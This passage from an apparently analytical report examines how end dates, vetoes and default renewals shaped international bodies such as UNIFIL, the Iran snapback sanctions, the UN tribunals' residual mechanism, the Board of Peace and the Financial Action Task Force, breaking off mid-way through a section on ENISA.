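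| Resolution 2790, 28 August | Operations end on 31 December 2026; withdrawal within the following year | None; the Secretary-General to suggest later arrangements by 1 June 2026 |

The United States objected to the revised draft under the silence procedure on 22 August. France then dropped the conditions and the strategic review. In return, the mission got four more months of operations than the United States had offered, and up to a year to withdraw. The Council adopted the text unanimously, three days before the mandate would have expired.

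The outcome fits the bargaining model in the previous section. Without a new resolution, UNIFIL would have lost its mandate at the end of August with thousands of troops in place and no plan for removing them. The other fourteen members wanted to avoid that more than the United States did, so they accepted a closure they did not want. With an open-ended mandate, the United States would have needed nine votes to close the mission, and it seems to have started with only its own.

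Members who voted for the resolution expressed reservations, according to the UN's record of the meeting, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025). China's delegate blamed "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member". Greece's delegate would have preferred to end the mandate when conditions allowed. The British delegate was disappointed that the Council could not base its decision on evidence about the effects of withdrawal.

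Members also disagreed about what UNIFIL was supposed to achieve. Israel's delegate said it had failed because Hezbollah had built a vast arsenal in the area it patrolled, and complained that its reports rarely named the group. The American government made a similar charge. UN officials reply that the Council never told UNIFIL to disarm Hezbollah. "My mandate is to support the Lebanese Armed Forces", its commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, said in ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026). In the resolution, reproduced in UN Peacekeeping's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025), the Council welcomes the mission's progress in finding weapons caches.

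A reasonable argument against UNIFIL is that a mission that cannot stop an armed build-up around its own bases may not be worth keeping, whatever its mandate. A strategic review could have tested that argument. Instead, the Council decided to end the mission, the heaviest penalty available, without settling the standard for judging it or gathering the evidence. Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability includes all three parts: a standard, evidence and a penalty.

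### The withdrawal from Lebanon, as of early December 2026

The plan assumed that the Lebanese army would take over in the south. On 2 March 2026 a new war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah, and Israeli forces now occupy much of the area. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) noted that seven peacekeepers had died by the start of July. Several Council members took the fighting as proof that the UN should keep a presence there, but the United States seemed unwilling to reconsider.

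The Secretary-General delivered his suggestions on 1 June. He offered three sizes of successor force:

| Uniformed personnel | What the force could do |
|---|---|
| About 5,525 | Observe the area up to the Litani River, verify violations there and beyond, place troops between the parties, and support the Lebanese army |
| About 3,370 | Verify violations south of the Litani, with only partial monitoring and less support for the army |
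| About 1,980 | Limited monitoring, with no ability to place troops between the parties |

A month later, Council members had still not discussed these options in a meeting. They were apparently waiting for talks in Washington, where Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement on 26 June that gave the UN no role. On 20 November, members restated their support for UNIFIL but did not name a replacement (Kossaify, 2026, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*).

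Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, told Sewell and Mroue (2026), in *Lebanon's prime minister says a proposal is underway to have UN peacekeepers*, that France was preparing a resolution to let UNIFIL keep some of its functions while it withdraws. He said American officials were "open to considering" this, and that it would allow time to agree on something more lasting. According to a newspaper report carried in MTV Lebanon's *صيغة فرنسية لـ"ما بعد اليونيفيل"... هذا ما تتضمّنه*, the draft would delay full withdrawal by six months, and France planned to show it to the permanent members first to avoid a veto.

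The draft would keep UNIFIL monitoring the ceasefire, helping the Lebanese army clear mines and passing messages between the two armies, as NEWSru.co.il's *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026) reported on 3 December. Under the existing plan, all or nearly all troops would leave by the middle of 2027 and the mission would finish withdrawing by the end of that year. Israel and the United States oppose a similar new force, and Israel has proposed that private security companies monitor some areas instead.

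If the Council adopts nothing by 31 December, about 7,500 peacekeepers will begin to leave the next day under resolution 2790. They may still guard UN staff and property, rescue aid workers in danger, and help protect civilians and aid deliveries as far as they can, but they will no longer have a mandate to monitor the Blue Line. Some 11,000 people who remain in villages inside the Israeli-occupied area depend on UNIFIL to escort the convoys that connect them with the rest of Lebanon. The resolution does not make clear whether those escorts can continue.

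## What happens when one member can block a renewal, or block an ending?

The United States ended the Lebanon mission without casting a veto, because the other members gave way first. Vetoes of renewals are rare. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) counts four vetoes in 2025, two by the United States on Gaza and two by Russia on amendments to a draft about Ukraine, and none stopped a renewal. When permanent members have vetoed renewals, they have closed bodies that most of the Council wanted to keep. A permanent member can also keep a measure with no end date in force after most members have turned against it, by vetoing any resolution to end it.

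### Vetoed renewals

In the 1990s the UN stationed about 1,000 troops in Macedonia to stop the wars elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia from spreading there. It was the UN's first purely preventive force. The Secretary-General recommended extending its mandate by six months, and on 25 February 1999 thirteen Security Council members voted in favour. Russia abstained and China vetoed the extension, so the mandate ended three days later. China's ambassador said that Macedonia was stable and that the UN should spend its limited money elsewhere. Many diplomats suspected that China used its veto because Macedonia had established diplomatic relations with Taiwan a month earlier.

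No UN force replaced the one in Macedonia after the veto. A small European monitoring mission stayed on, and NATO already had troops in the country because of the crisis in neighbouring Kosovo. In early 2001 ethnic Albanian insurgents began fighting the Macedonian government, and that August NATO sent a force to collect their weapons after a peace deal. It is unclear whether keeping the UN troops would have prevented the insurgency, because the Kosovo war had transformed the border they used to watch, and a much larger NATO presence in the region did not prevent it.

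The veto that closed the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria had more to do with the body's own work. Since 2015, the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, had run a joint team to identify who was responsible for the attacks. On 24 October 2017, the United States called a vote on renewing the team's mandate for a year, two days before the team was due to report on a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal, reasonably arguing that members should read the report first. The report blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, and Russia rejected the findings, partly because the investigators had not visited the site.

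On 16 November the Council voted on two rival texts for keeping the team, and each side rejected the other's terms. Eleven members supported the American text, but Russia vetoed it. Bolivia put forward a Russian text that would have kept the team but reopened the Khan Shaykhun investigation, and it failed with four votes for and seven against. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day technical extension, which had twelve votes, and the mandate lapsed.

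Supporters of the old mandate moved to a forum where no member has a veto. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators. A new OPCW team started work in 2019 and published its first findings in April 2020, almost two and a half years after the old mandate lapsed. It blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks.

The UN's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia's ambassador said the panel had lost its objectivity. Russia had also wanted an end date for the sanctions, but the United States and its allies refused. At the time of the veto, the panel was looking into reports that Russia was itself breaching the sanctions by buying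 North Korean weapons.

The panel closed on 30 April 2024. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a monitoring team of their own, which published its first report in May 2025. The team has no UN mandate and all its members are critics of North Korea, which makes its findings easier for Russia to dismiss. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had a standing mandate to debate every veto (Security Council Report, 2026), but it cannot overturn one, so it could not save the panel.

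A member sometimes blocks a renewal to win a concession on a separate issue. On 30 June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN police mission in Bosnia, although it supported the mission, because it wanted immunity from the new International Criminal Court for peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court. The Council extended the mission briefly twice, then on 12 July granted the immunity for twelve months and renewed the mission. The immunity had to be renewed every year, and the Council extended it once. In 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had appeared, the United States could not get enough votes for another extension. It withdrew its request, and the immunity lapsed.

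### A renewal that lost a majority vote

The UN group investigating abuses in Yemen's war lost its mandate even though no member of the Human Rights Council has a veto. The Council, a UN body of 47 states, created the Group of Eminent Experts in 2017 to investigate all sides. The group found that the Saudi-led coalition, the Yemeni government and the Houthi rebels might all have committed war crimes. Before the mandate ended, members renewed it three times, the last time by 22 votes to 12.

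On 7 October 2021 the Human Rights Council voted on a Dutch proposal to renew the experts' mandate for another two years. Bahrain, a member of the Saudi-led coalition, asked for the vote and accused the experts of spreading misinformation. The proposal lost by 21 votes to 18, with seven abstentions. The Council had never before defeated a draft resolution. Saudi Arabia was not a member at the time, but it had lobbied hard against renewal. It needed only enough governments to vote no or abstain, whatever they thought of the experts' work.

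The Human Rights Council did not replace the group with another international investigation. A Security Council panel continued to monitor sanctions on Yemen, and the Yemeni government had its own commission of inquiry, but neither did the same job. In February 2022 the Norwegian Refugee Council reported that civilian deaths and injuries had risen from 823 in the four months before the experts' mandate ended to 1,535 in the four months after. The fighting escalated in those months for several other reasons, so the figures don't prove that the vote made the war more brutal.

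### Caron's reverse veto and the sanctions on Iraq

A permanent member can also stop the Security Council from ending a measure that has no end date. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this power the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. He also concluded that Council resolutions do not expire automatically when circumstances change, so a measure with no end date remains in force until the Council adopts another resolution.

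His main example was Iraq. The Council imposed sweeping trade sanctions in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and gave them no end date. As the harm to ordinary Iraqis became clear, other governments pressed for relief. According to Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, the reverse veto of the United States prevented any easing of the sanctions. The Council lifted most of them only in May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown the Iraqi government. The sanctions could continue without a vote, but the programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine needed renewing about every six months, so its supporters had to keep finding votes.

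Caron proposed that a resolution should set its own voting rule for ending the measure it creates. A large majority of the Council could then end the measure even if a permanent member objected. Galbraith points out that this would have strengthened the ten elected members. The permanent members never adopted the proposal as a general practice.

Members of the Security Council adopted end dates for sanctions. *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon, 2014) traces the demand for end dates directly to the sanctions on Iraq. France argued that sanctions should always have a time limit. The United States and the United Kingdom feared that a limit would weaken their leverage, because the target would be expected to do far less than the resolution demanded. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend sanctions on a government that had not complied. Opponents of time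 limits also feared a veto at every renewal. A Council working group spent more than two years on the question and gave up in 2003 without agreement.

Boon found that most sanctions in civil wars came to have twelve-month terms, while those against terrorism and nuclear proliferation tended to be indefinite. Sanctions with short terms could still last a long time. In December 2013, for example, the Council extended its sanctions on Liberia for another year, although most observers thought the sanctions had already achieved their purpose.

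The fear of a veto also turned out to be justified. On 30 August 2023 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of the sanctions on people obstructing Mali's peace agreement and of the panel that monitored those sanctions. Mali's military government had asked for the sanctions to end. Russia proposed a final year of sanctions without the panel, but no other member voted for this. The sanctions and the panel both ended. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) took this as one of several signs of growing unease with UN sanctions.

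### Missions that continue by default

The Security Council created the UN mission in Kosovo in June 1999 for an initial period of twelve months, after which it continues "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The United States, the United Kingdom and France recognise it, but Russia and China do not. The mission once ran Kosovo's courts, police and customs. Kosovo's own institutions and a European Union mission have since taken over most of that work. The United States has repeatedly called for the UN mission to wind down, but either Russia or China can veto a decision to close it.

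The clause covers the NATO-led peacekeeping force in Kosovo as well as the UN mission, so it also protects something Western governments want. With an annual expiry date, Russia could have threatened the force's legal basis every year after 2008. As it is, neither side can use a deadline against the other. The drawback is that the UN mission continues even though most of its original job is over.

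The two observer missions from the 1940s have no end date. The older one has monitored truces between Israel and its neighbours since 1948. Some of its unarmed observers work in southern Lebanon alongside UNIFIL, and their mandate does not end when UNIFIL's does. The other mission watches the ceasefire between India and Pakistan in Kashmir. India has argued since the 1970s that this mission lost its purpose when the two countries agreed on a new line of control after their 1971 war. Pakistan disagrees. The UN holds that only the Security Council can end the mission, so it remains, although Indian officials have largely stopped dealing with it.

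Both missions are small and cost little by UN standards, so governments have less reason to fight over closing them than they had over the sanctions on Iraq.

### Snapback

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 contained a way around both kinds of veto. Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Western negotiators worried that if Iran later broke the deal, they would not have the votes to impose sanctions again. But if the sanctions stayed in place, Iran would have little reason to sign.

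Resolution 2231 solved this by changing the question on which the Council would vote. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". If the Council did not then adopt a resolution within thirty days to continue the sanctions relief, the old sanctions came back automatically. A permanent member could therefore complain and then veto that resolution. Germany and Iran could complain too, but without a veto they could not ensure that the sanctions would return.

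Galbraith calls this a "trigger termination" and divides it into who can use the trigger, what standard they must apply, and how long the ending takes. Drafters can vary each part, for example by requiring two permanent members to act together, or by leaving the finding to the Secretary-General, as the Council had done with some sanctions on the Taliban. Like an expiry date, a trigger can win over a doubtful state, and it is more flexible because the state can act whenever trouble arises. But when one state can use the trigger based only on its own belief, there is little protection against abuse. Galbraith thought the low threshold was worth that risk in Iran's case and recommended higher ones in future.

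An early dispute was over who could still use snapback. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, then tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal. The Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but few other states accepted this, and it dropped the claim in February 2021.

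France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits and had cut back its cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The Europeans also faced a deadline of 18 October, when resolution 2231 and the snapback power in it were due to expire. They offered to delay for up to six months if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium, but judged that it had not done enough.

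On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received four. Neither text came close to the nine votes needed to pass, so the Europeans did not need their vetoes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time.

Russia and China do not accept the result. They say the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had no right to use snapback, and that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 as planned. On 9 June 2026 Russia objected to a briefing by the committee that oversees the restored sanctions, arguing that the subject was no longer on the Council's list. According to Security Council Report, members put the item on the agenda by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The vote was procedural, so no veto applied.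 An automatic default can change legal obligations without a further vote, but it can't make governments that reject the change enforce the sanctions.

The restored sanctions have no end date. The United States, the United Kingdom and France now each hold a reverse veto over them, as the United States once did over the sanctions on Iraq.

### The residual mechanism for the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals

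The Council tried a milder design when it wound down its two war crimes tribunals. According to Gatti Santana's *Address to the United Nations Security Council* (2026), the Council created a residual mechanism in December 2010 to take over their remaining work, and the tribunals closed in 2015 and 2017. The mechanism's work includes supervising prison sentences, protecting witnesses and keeping the archives.

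Resolution 1966, which established the mechanism, gave it an initial term of four years from July 2012. The Council reviews its progress before the end of each term, and the mechanism then continues for another two years unless the Council decides otherwise. The mechanism is therefore not supposed to close because members fail to agree. In the speech *The UK will continue to work with others*, McIntyre, a British legal adviser, recalls that the Council intended it to be a "small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time.

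The prosecutor's job works differently, because it has a fixed term that ends unless the Council renews it. In June 2024, fourteen members voted to reappoint Serge Brammertz for two years and Russia abstained (United Nations, *Adopting Resolution 2740 (2024), Security Council Reappoints Serge Brammertz of Belgium*, 2024). His term ran out on 30 June 2026, when the mechanism's own two-year period also ended.

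The 2026 review began with a plan to shrink the mechanism sharply. The mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, told the Council on 12 June that the mechanism could cut staffing by nearly 90 per cent and hand its archives and its work helping national courts to the UN Secretariat. A few judicial tasks, such as decisions on releasing prisoners, would stay at the international level, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026) reports that members broadly agreed the mechanism should close in an orderly way but disagreed about how. They could not agree on the statement that usually accompanies the review, and Security Council Report expected a resolution by the end of June in its *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

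By the end of June 2026, the Security Council had not agreed on the future of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals. Russia, supported by China, wanted a final closing date and objected to almost every paragraph of the draft that would have extended the prosecutor's term, according to Latif (2026), in *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?*. Most other members refused to set a closing date because they feared for the enforcement of sentences and the protection of witnesses. On 27 July there was still no agreement, and a meeting on 30 July was possible. The Russian foreign ministry had already declared that the mechanism no longer existed, according to Sputnik Serbia's 3 July report, *Русија: Међународни резидуални механизам за кривичне трибунале престао да постоји* (2026). The ministry accused the mechanism of inefficiency and of trying to prolong its own mandate.

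Russia's legal claim looks weak. The Council had not decided to end the mechanism, and without such a decision it continues for another two years by default. But the text provides for continuation "following" each review, so a state could argue that the members never completed this one. Drafters could avoid the problem by making the extension depend on the date alone.

The prosecutor's term gave Russia more leverage than the mechanism's own clause did. Russia could not close the mechanism by voting no, but it could withhold its consent to an appointment and ask for a closing date in exchange for it. A body with a secure mandate is still vulnerable if one member can block a post or budget it depends on.

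### The Board of Peace

In all these cases a group of states decides whether to renew, but at the Board of Peace one person does. In resolution 2803, adopted in November 2025, the Security Council welcomed the Board as a transitional body for Gaza and authorised its work there until 31 December 2027. The White House announced in *President Trump Ratifies Board of Peace in Historic Ceremony* (2026) that Donald Trump, the Board's chairman, had ratified its charter in Davos in January 2026. *The Charter of the Board of Peace* (Moitra, 2026) notes that the charter, which does not mention Gaza, gives the Board a much broader purpose than the Council did.

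Magid's *Full text* reproduces the version of the charter sent to governments with their invitations. Under Article 10.2, the Board dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November. He can also dissolve it whenever he considers this "necessary or appropriate". The members have no vote on either decision, and amending that chapter requires every member's approval and his confirmation. He has the final say on what the charter means, and he can lose his post only if he resigns or the executive board, which he selects, unanimously finds him incapacitated.

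Article 2.2(c) limits each member state to a term of three years from the date the charter took effect, "subject to renewal by the Chairman". A state that pays more than $1 billion in cash in the first year is exempt. Two-thirds of the members can overrule the chairman if he removes a state in the middle of its term, but the charter gives them no such power if he lets the term run out. In most bodies with an end date, the members instead decide whether to renew the organisation. Here, members can leave at once and their contributions are voluntary, but they cannot use the expiry date to hold the chairman to account.

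The Security Council's end date is a separate check, and it covers only Gaza. Both dates happen to fall on 31 December 2027:

| | The Board as an organisation | The Security Council's mandate for Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Who can renew it | The chairman | Nine Council members, with no veto |
| Deadline for renewal | 21 November 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| If nobody acts | The Board dissolves | The authorisation lapses |
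| Who can block renewal alone | The chairman | Any permanent member |

The chairman could renew the Board in November, and Russia or China could then veto the extension of its mandate in December. The Board would survive as an organisation but lose the Council's authority for its work in Gaza. The Council could also extend the mandate after the chairman had let the Board dissolve, and there would be nobody to carry it out.

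### Choosing which mistake to risk

Founders cannot guarantee both that a good body will survive and that a bad one will end, but they can estimate which mistake is more likely.

Suppose a body's founders think there is an 80% chance that it will deserve to continue when its term ends. If it deserves to continue, there is a 20% chance that a veto holder will block its renewal. If it does not, and its mandate is open-ended, there is a 90% chance that a veto holder will block its closure. The risk of a wrongful ending under an expiry clause is then 16% (0.8 × 0.2), nearly the same as the 18% risk of a wrongful continuation under an open-ended mandate (0.2 × 0.9). If the founders instead put the chance that the body will deserve to continue at 95%, the risks become 19% and 4.5%, and the expiry clause looks much worse. These figures assume that members always let a bad body expire. The repeated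 renewal of sanctions on Liberia suggests that they do not, which would make the expiry clause riskier than the figures show.

Wrongly ending a body or measure may also do a very different amount of harm from wrongly continuing it. A wrongful ending matters less if supporters can quickly rebuild the body elsewhere. The OPCW could take over in Syria because it already had inspectors, a treaty and a voting rule without a veto. No similar organization was ready to take over in Yemen. A wrongful continuation matters most when the measure hurts people who have no vote on it. An unnecessary observer mission in Kashmir wastes some money, whereas the sanctions on Iraq harmed millions of civilians for more than a decade.

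This suggests giving coercive measures an end date and letting the people who monitor them continue by default. The Security Council did the opposite with North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, but the Council had to vote every year to renew the mandate of the experts who reported on them, until Russia vetoed a renewal.

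## Why did the Financial Action Task Force give up its expiry date?

Governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 as a temporary body to fight money laundering. They renewed its mandate four times, always before it ran out, and removed the end date in April 2019. Ministers explained that money laundering and terrorist financing had turned out to be lasting problems, but this had been just as true at earlier renewals. By 2019 the FATF had also become much larger and more important, and no member seems to have wanted the option of letting it close.

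### Standards without a treaty

The FATF has no founding treaty. Its current mandate, the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FATF's members are governments, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. They write standards, known as the FATF Recommendations, and inspect one another's compliance. Their delegates meet at least three times a year in a plenary, which decides by consensus.

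The FATF puts pressure on countries by naming them. It publishes a "grey list" of countries it is monitoring while they fix weaknesses in their controls, and a shorter "black list" of high-risk countries such as North Korea. Foreign banks may then check customers from listed countries more closely or stop serving them. The FATF can also call for countermeasures, such as limits on dealings with a country's banks. In the FATF's 2012 declaration, *Ministers renew the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force until 2020*, ministers called it "essential" that all countries apply countermeasures when asked.

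Countries that are not members can also suffer the consequences. Monaco, a non-member, went on the grey list in June 2024, and in September 2026 it was reporting major progress ahead of a visit from the FATF (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit*). In a 2019 speech, the FATF's president, Marshall Billingslea, said that the organisation had publicly identified 69 jurisdictions and that 55 of them had made the necessary reforms as a result (FATF, 2019). Billingslea was describing his own organisation, and some of the 55 might have reformed anyway, but his figures suggest that the FATF's lists have a good deal of force even though it has no legal powers.

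### Five fixed terms

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, set up the task force at their Paris summit in July 1989 and asked for a report on money laundering by April 1990. Its 16 members produced forty recommendations, then stayed on to check their own compliance. A legal commentary, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), divides the years up to 2020 into five terms.

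| Term | Length | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1994 | 5 years | First standards, aimed at drug money; checks on members from 1991 |
| 1994–1999 | 5 years | Standards extended in 1996 to the proceeds of other serious crimes |
| 1999–2004 | 5 years | Plan to spread the standards worldwide; terrorist financing added in 2001 |
| 2004–2012 | 8 years | Financing of weapons proliferation added in 2008 |
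| 2012–2020 | 8 years | Inspections to test whether laws work as well as whether they exist |
| From 12 April 2019 | No end date | Ministers to meet every two years |

Members evidently did not need a deadline to change the mandate, since they made the two largest additions between renewals. They took on terrorist financing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the mandate still had almost three years to run. FATF's official history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), dates the work on weapons proliferation to 2012, but the ministers' declaration of that year traces it to a revised mandate from 2008. *Financial Action Task Force Issues Revised Mandate for 2008-2012* (Zagaris, 2008) dates that revision to 12 April 2008, when the mandate was still due to expire in December 2012.

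The FATF moved to eight-year terms in 2004. Shortly before ministers met that May, the secretariat announced that the FATF would "only continue to exist if its member governments agree that it is necessary", according to BFSB's *FATF Under Review* (2004). Ministers agreed to extend the mandate on 14 May, three and a half months before it was due to expire. The new mandate, attached to a press release from FATF (2004), justified the longer term by the need for "stability and continuity" and by the added work on terrorist financing. It also allowed for a review halfway through.

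In 2012 ministers chose another fixed term for the FATF. They said that its task force structure "has served it well" and that it should keep its flexibility.

### The decision of April 2019

In its annual report for 2017–18, FATF said it was reviewing its mandate and exploring ways to improve its "institutional basis", with support from the G20 group of major economies. By then, its secretariat had grown from three people to about 50 and its membership from 16 to 38 since the G7 set it up, and 205 jurisdictions had committed to its core standards. Its president had also held a seat at meetings of G20 finance ministers since 2017.

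When ministers met in Washington on 12 April 2019, Billingslea told them that an open-ended mandate made sense because the FATF had evolved "from a temporary forum to a continuing public and political commitment". He also said it needed the resources to do its job. The announcement that followed (FATF, 2019) described the threats as "enduring concerns" that required sustained political commitment.

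None of this explains what harm the expiry date had done. Even if the problem was a lasting one, ministers could have renewed the mandate for another eight years, as they had in 2012. The practical case for permanence was probably stronger than the one they made in public. Inspecting every country takes years, and the round of inspections that ministers had endorsed in 2012 was still unfinished in 2019. Members also adopted a new funding model at the same meeting, and planning budgets and recruiting staff are easier for an organisation that is not due to close. Status may have mattered too, since the official history describes the decision as turning a "time-bound task force" into an international organisation.

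Billingslea also wanted ministers to pay more attention. They had last met in 2012, when the mandate needed renewing, and he said a review of the priorities they had set then was "long overdue". If ministers met only when the mandate was expiring, removing the end date could have ended their meetings. He therefore proposed a ministerial meeting every four years. In the declaration they adopted, ministers agreed to meet every two years, starting in 2022.

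The published documents do not explain the change. One possible reason is that ministers also extended the president's term from one year to two, and under the new mandate each president presents priorities to ministers at the start of a term. Meeting every two years gives every president a turn, whereas meeting every four would have left out every second one. It also means that ministers meet four times in eight years, the length of an old mandate.

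### What replaced the expiry date

Under the 2019 mandate, ministers meet every two years to set the FATF's direction and "review, as necessary, this Mandate". They can ask for extra meetings. The FATF is accountable to them, and its president reports to them every year.

The words "as necessary" leave ministers free to meet without reviewing the mandate. The rules on smaller matters are stricter. The plenary must periodically review whether observer organisations still qualify, and the make-up of the steering group, which advises the president, comes up for review every two years. The mandate has no benchmarks, no independent evaluation and no requirement to decide whether the FATF should continue, and the FATF carries on if ministers disagree or do nothing.

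A dissatisfied member can therefore no longer demand concessions for agreeing to renew the mandate. It can still leave, which is much easier than leaving a treaty because the mandate creates no legal obligations.

The open-ended mandate may also have spared the FATF a difficult negotiation. The FATF's *Ministerial Declarations* notes that Russia's membership has been suspended since 24 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Another eight-year term would have ended in 2028, when members might have had to decide whether renewal required Russia's consent.

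### The ministerial meetings since 2019

Ministers have kept to their timetable. They met in Washington on 21 April 2022, reaffirmed that the FATF was permanent and agreed on a strategy against illicit finance, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. They met again on 18 April 2024 and promised to close gaps in how countries apply the standards, including those on who really owns companies (Damiani, in *FATF member states ministers pledge to step up their efforts*).

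Ministers last met on 17 April 2026. According to FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), they agreed to concentrate on fraud, including organised scam centres, and to direct effort to the areas of greatest risk. They also committed to strengthening the FATF's principles of internal governance, according to a summary of the declaration by a Mexican accountants' institute, IMCP (2026). The next meeting is due in 2028.

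Officials had done most of the work before the ministers met. The plenary agreed on priorities for 2026–2028 in February, then sent them to ministers for endorsement (FATF, 2026). By 9 April, eight days before the meeting, EU governments had authorised the European Commission to sign the declaration, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026). This is normal for a ministerial meeting, and ministers can influence a text through their officials during drafting. But it leaves them little room to examine the organisation when they meet. The announcements from 2024 and 2026 discuss criminals and the failings of governments at some length, but do not mention a review of the mandate.

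Regular meetings have therefore fixed the problem Billingslea complained of, that ministers rarely discussed the FATF. There is less sign that ministers use the meetings to judge how well the FATF works.

### Did the renewals hold the FATF to account?

A critic could say that the renewals only made the FATF bigger. No term was shorter than the one before, and members kept adding work without dropping any of the main tasks. In 2004 the members wrote that the FATF had "perhaps approached the limit of members" if it was to keep its character. It had 33 members then and has 40 now, including Russia.

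The timing weakens part of this criticism. Members added terrorist financing and weapons proliferation in the middle of a term, so the FATF would probably have grown in much the same way without an expiry date. The renewals also brought modest discipline. In 2004 members asked for a system of annual financial statements and for the plenary to be told which governments were behind on their payments. They were also reviewing how the FATF organised its work, and wanted to finish before the new mandate began. Any competent board could have made these sensible improvements without the threat of closure.

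Defenders of expiry dates can reply, with some justification, that each deadline made governments explain why they still needed the FATF. The FATF described the review of its future mission as a major task of 1997–98, more than a year before the term ended, and that review produced the plan to spread the standards worldwide. After 2012, with no renewal due for eight years, ministers went seven years without meeting.

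The explanations could be formulaic, though. In the 1998 statement, reproduced in USINFO's *Ministerial Meeting Statement on Money Laundering*, ministers noted "considerable progress" since 1989 but saw "an obvious need for further mobilization" to "deepen and widen" the work. The 2004 mandate repeated the phrase "considerable progress" and described "an obvious need for continuing mobilisation" to "deepen and broaden" the work. It seems to have been adapted from the earlier text. Members had restated the FATF's purpose, but nothing in the wording indicates that they had tested whether the FATF was achieving it.

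On this evidence, the renewals did more to make ministers set priorities than to hold the FATF to account. The public documents contain no case in which members used an expiry date to remove a major task, shorten a term or penalise poor work. But almost all of the evidence comes from the FATF and its members, who had little reason to publish their disagreements. Staff may also have worked harder because a renewal was coming, which official declarations would not show.

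The members' support for continuing the FATF is not very surprising, because they write its standards and run its inspections, so they were largely judging their own work. The FATF does sometimes list its own members, and Turkey was on one of its lists when ministers renewed the mandate in 2012. But most of the countries it has listed are not members and had no vote on whether it should continue.

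### Countries without a vote

Representatives of the FATF's members approved the mandates of 2004, 2012 and 2019. Non-members such as the Bahamas had no vote, though the FATF could list them. The Bahamas was on the first blacklist in 2000 and came off the following year. *FATF Renews Mandate*, from the country's financial services board (BFSB), reported the members' decision in 2004. The Bahamas was on the grey list when ministers made the mandate open-ended in 2019.

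Members knew this was a weakness. In the 2004 mandate they wrote that as many countries as possible should "feel themselves to be participants in the process". They suggested giving non-members more opportunities to contribute, for example by letting regions take turns presenting their concerns, but did not suggest giving non-members a say in the next renewal.

Non-members are now represented mainly by nine regional bodies, which are associate members of the FATF. These bodies can attend even closed plenary sessions, and at least one took part in the 2026 ministerial meeting, according to MENAFATF (2026), the body for the Middle East and North Africa. The Bahamas belongs to the Caribbean body. A regional body can therefore raise a listed country's complaint, but it represents many governments, and the full members still make the decision. Billingslea told ministers in 2019 that weaknesses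 were more pronounced outside the membership, so the countries most exposed to listing had the least influence over the mandate.

A few countries got a vote by joining the FATF. Russia and Israel were both on its blacklist in 2000. Russia joined in 2003, in time for the next year's renewal, and Israel joined in 2018, a few months before ministers removed the expiry date. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, was on the same list, but it is unlikely to join because the FATF looks for new members among "strategically important countries".

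## What became of other bodies created with an end date?

The FATF's members renewed its fixed term several times and then removed the time limit. The European Union did the same for its cybersecurity agency, and the United Nations for its Internet Governance Forum. The European Coal and Steel Community closed on schedule. The Climate Investment Funds have a sunset clause that their governing committees have never applied. Members of the satellite organisation Intelsat replaced its temporary arrangements with very different ones.

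### Two bodies that became permanent

EU legislators founded ENISA, which advises governments and EU institutions on cybersecurity, in March 2004 with a five-year term. The founding law required the European Commission to evaluate the agency before the term ended. The outside experts who evaluated it agreed that the EU needed such an agency, but found that it had too few specialists and that its location in Heraklion, on Crete, caused practical difficulties. In November 2007 the Commission proposed to fold ENISA's work into a new EU telecoms regulator.

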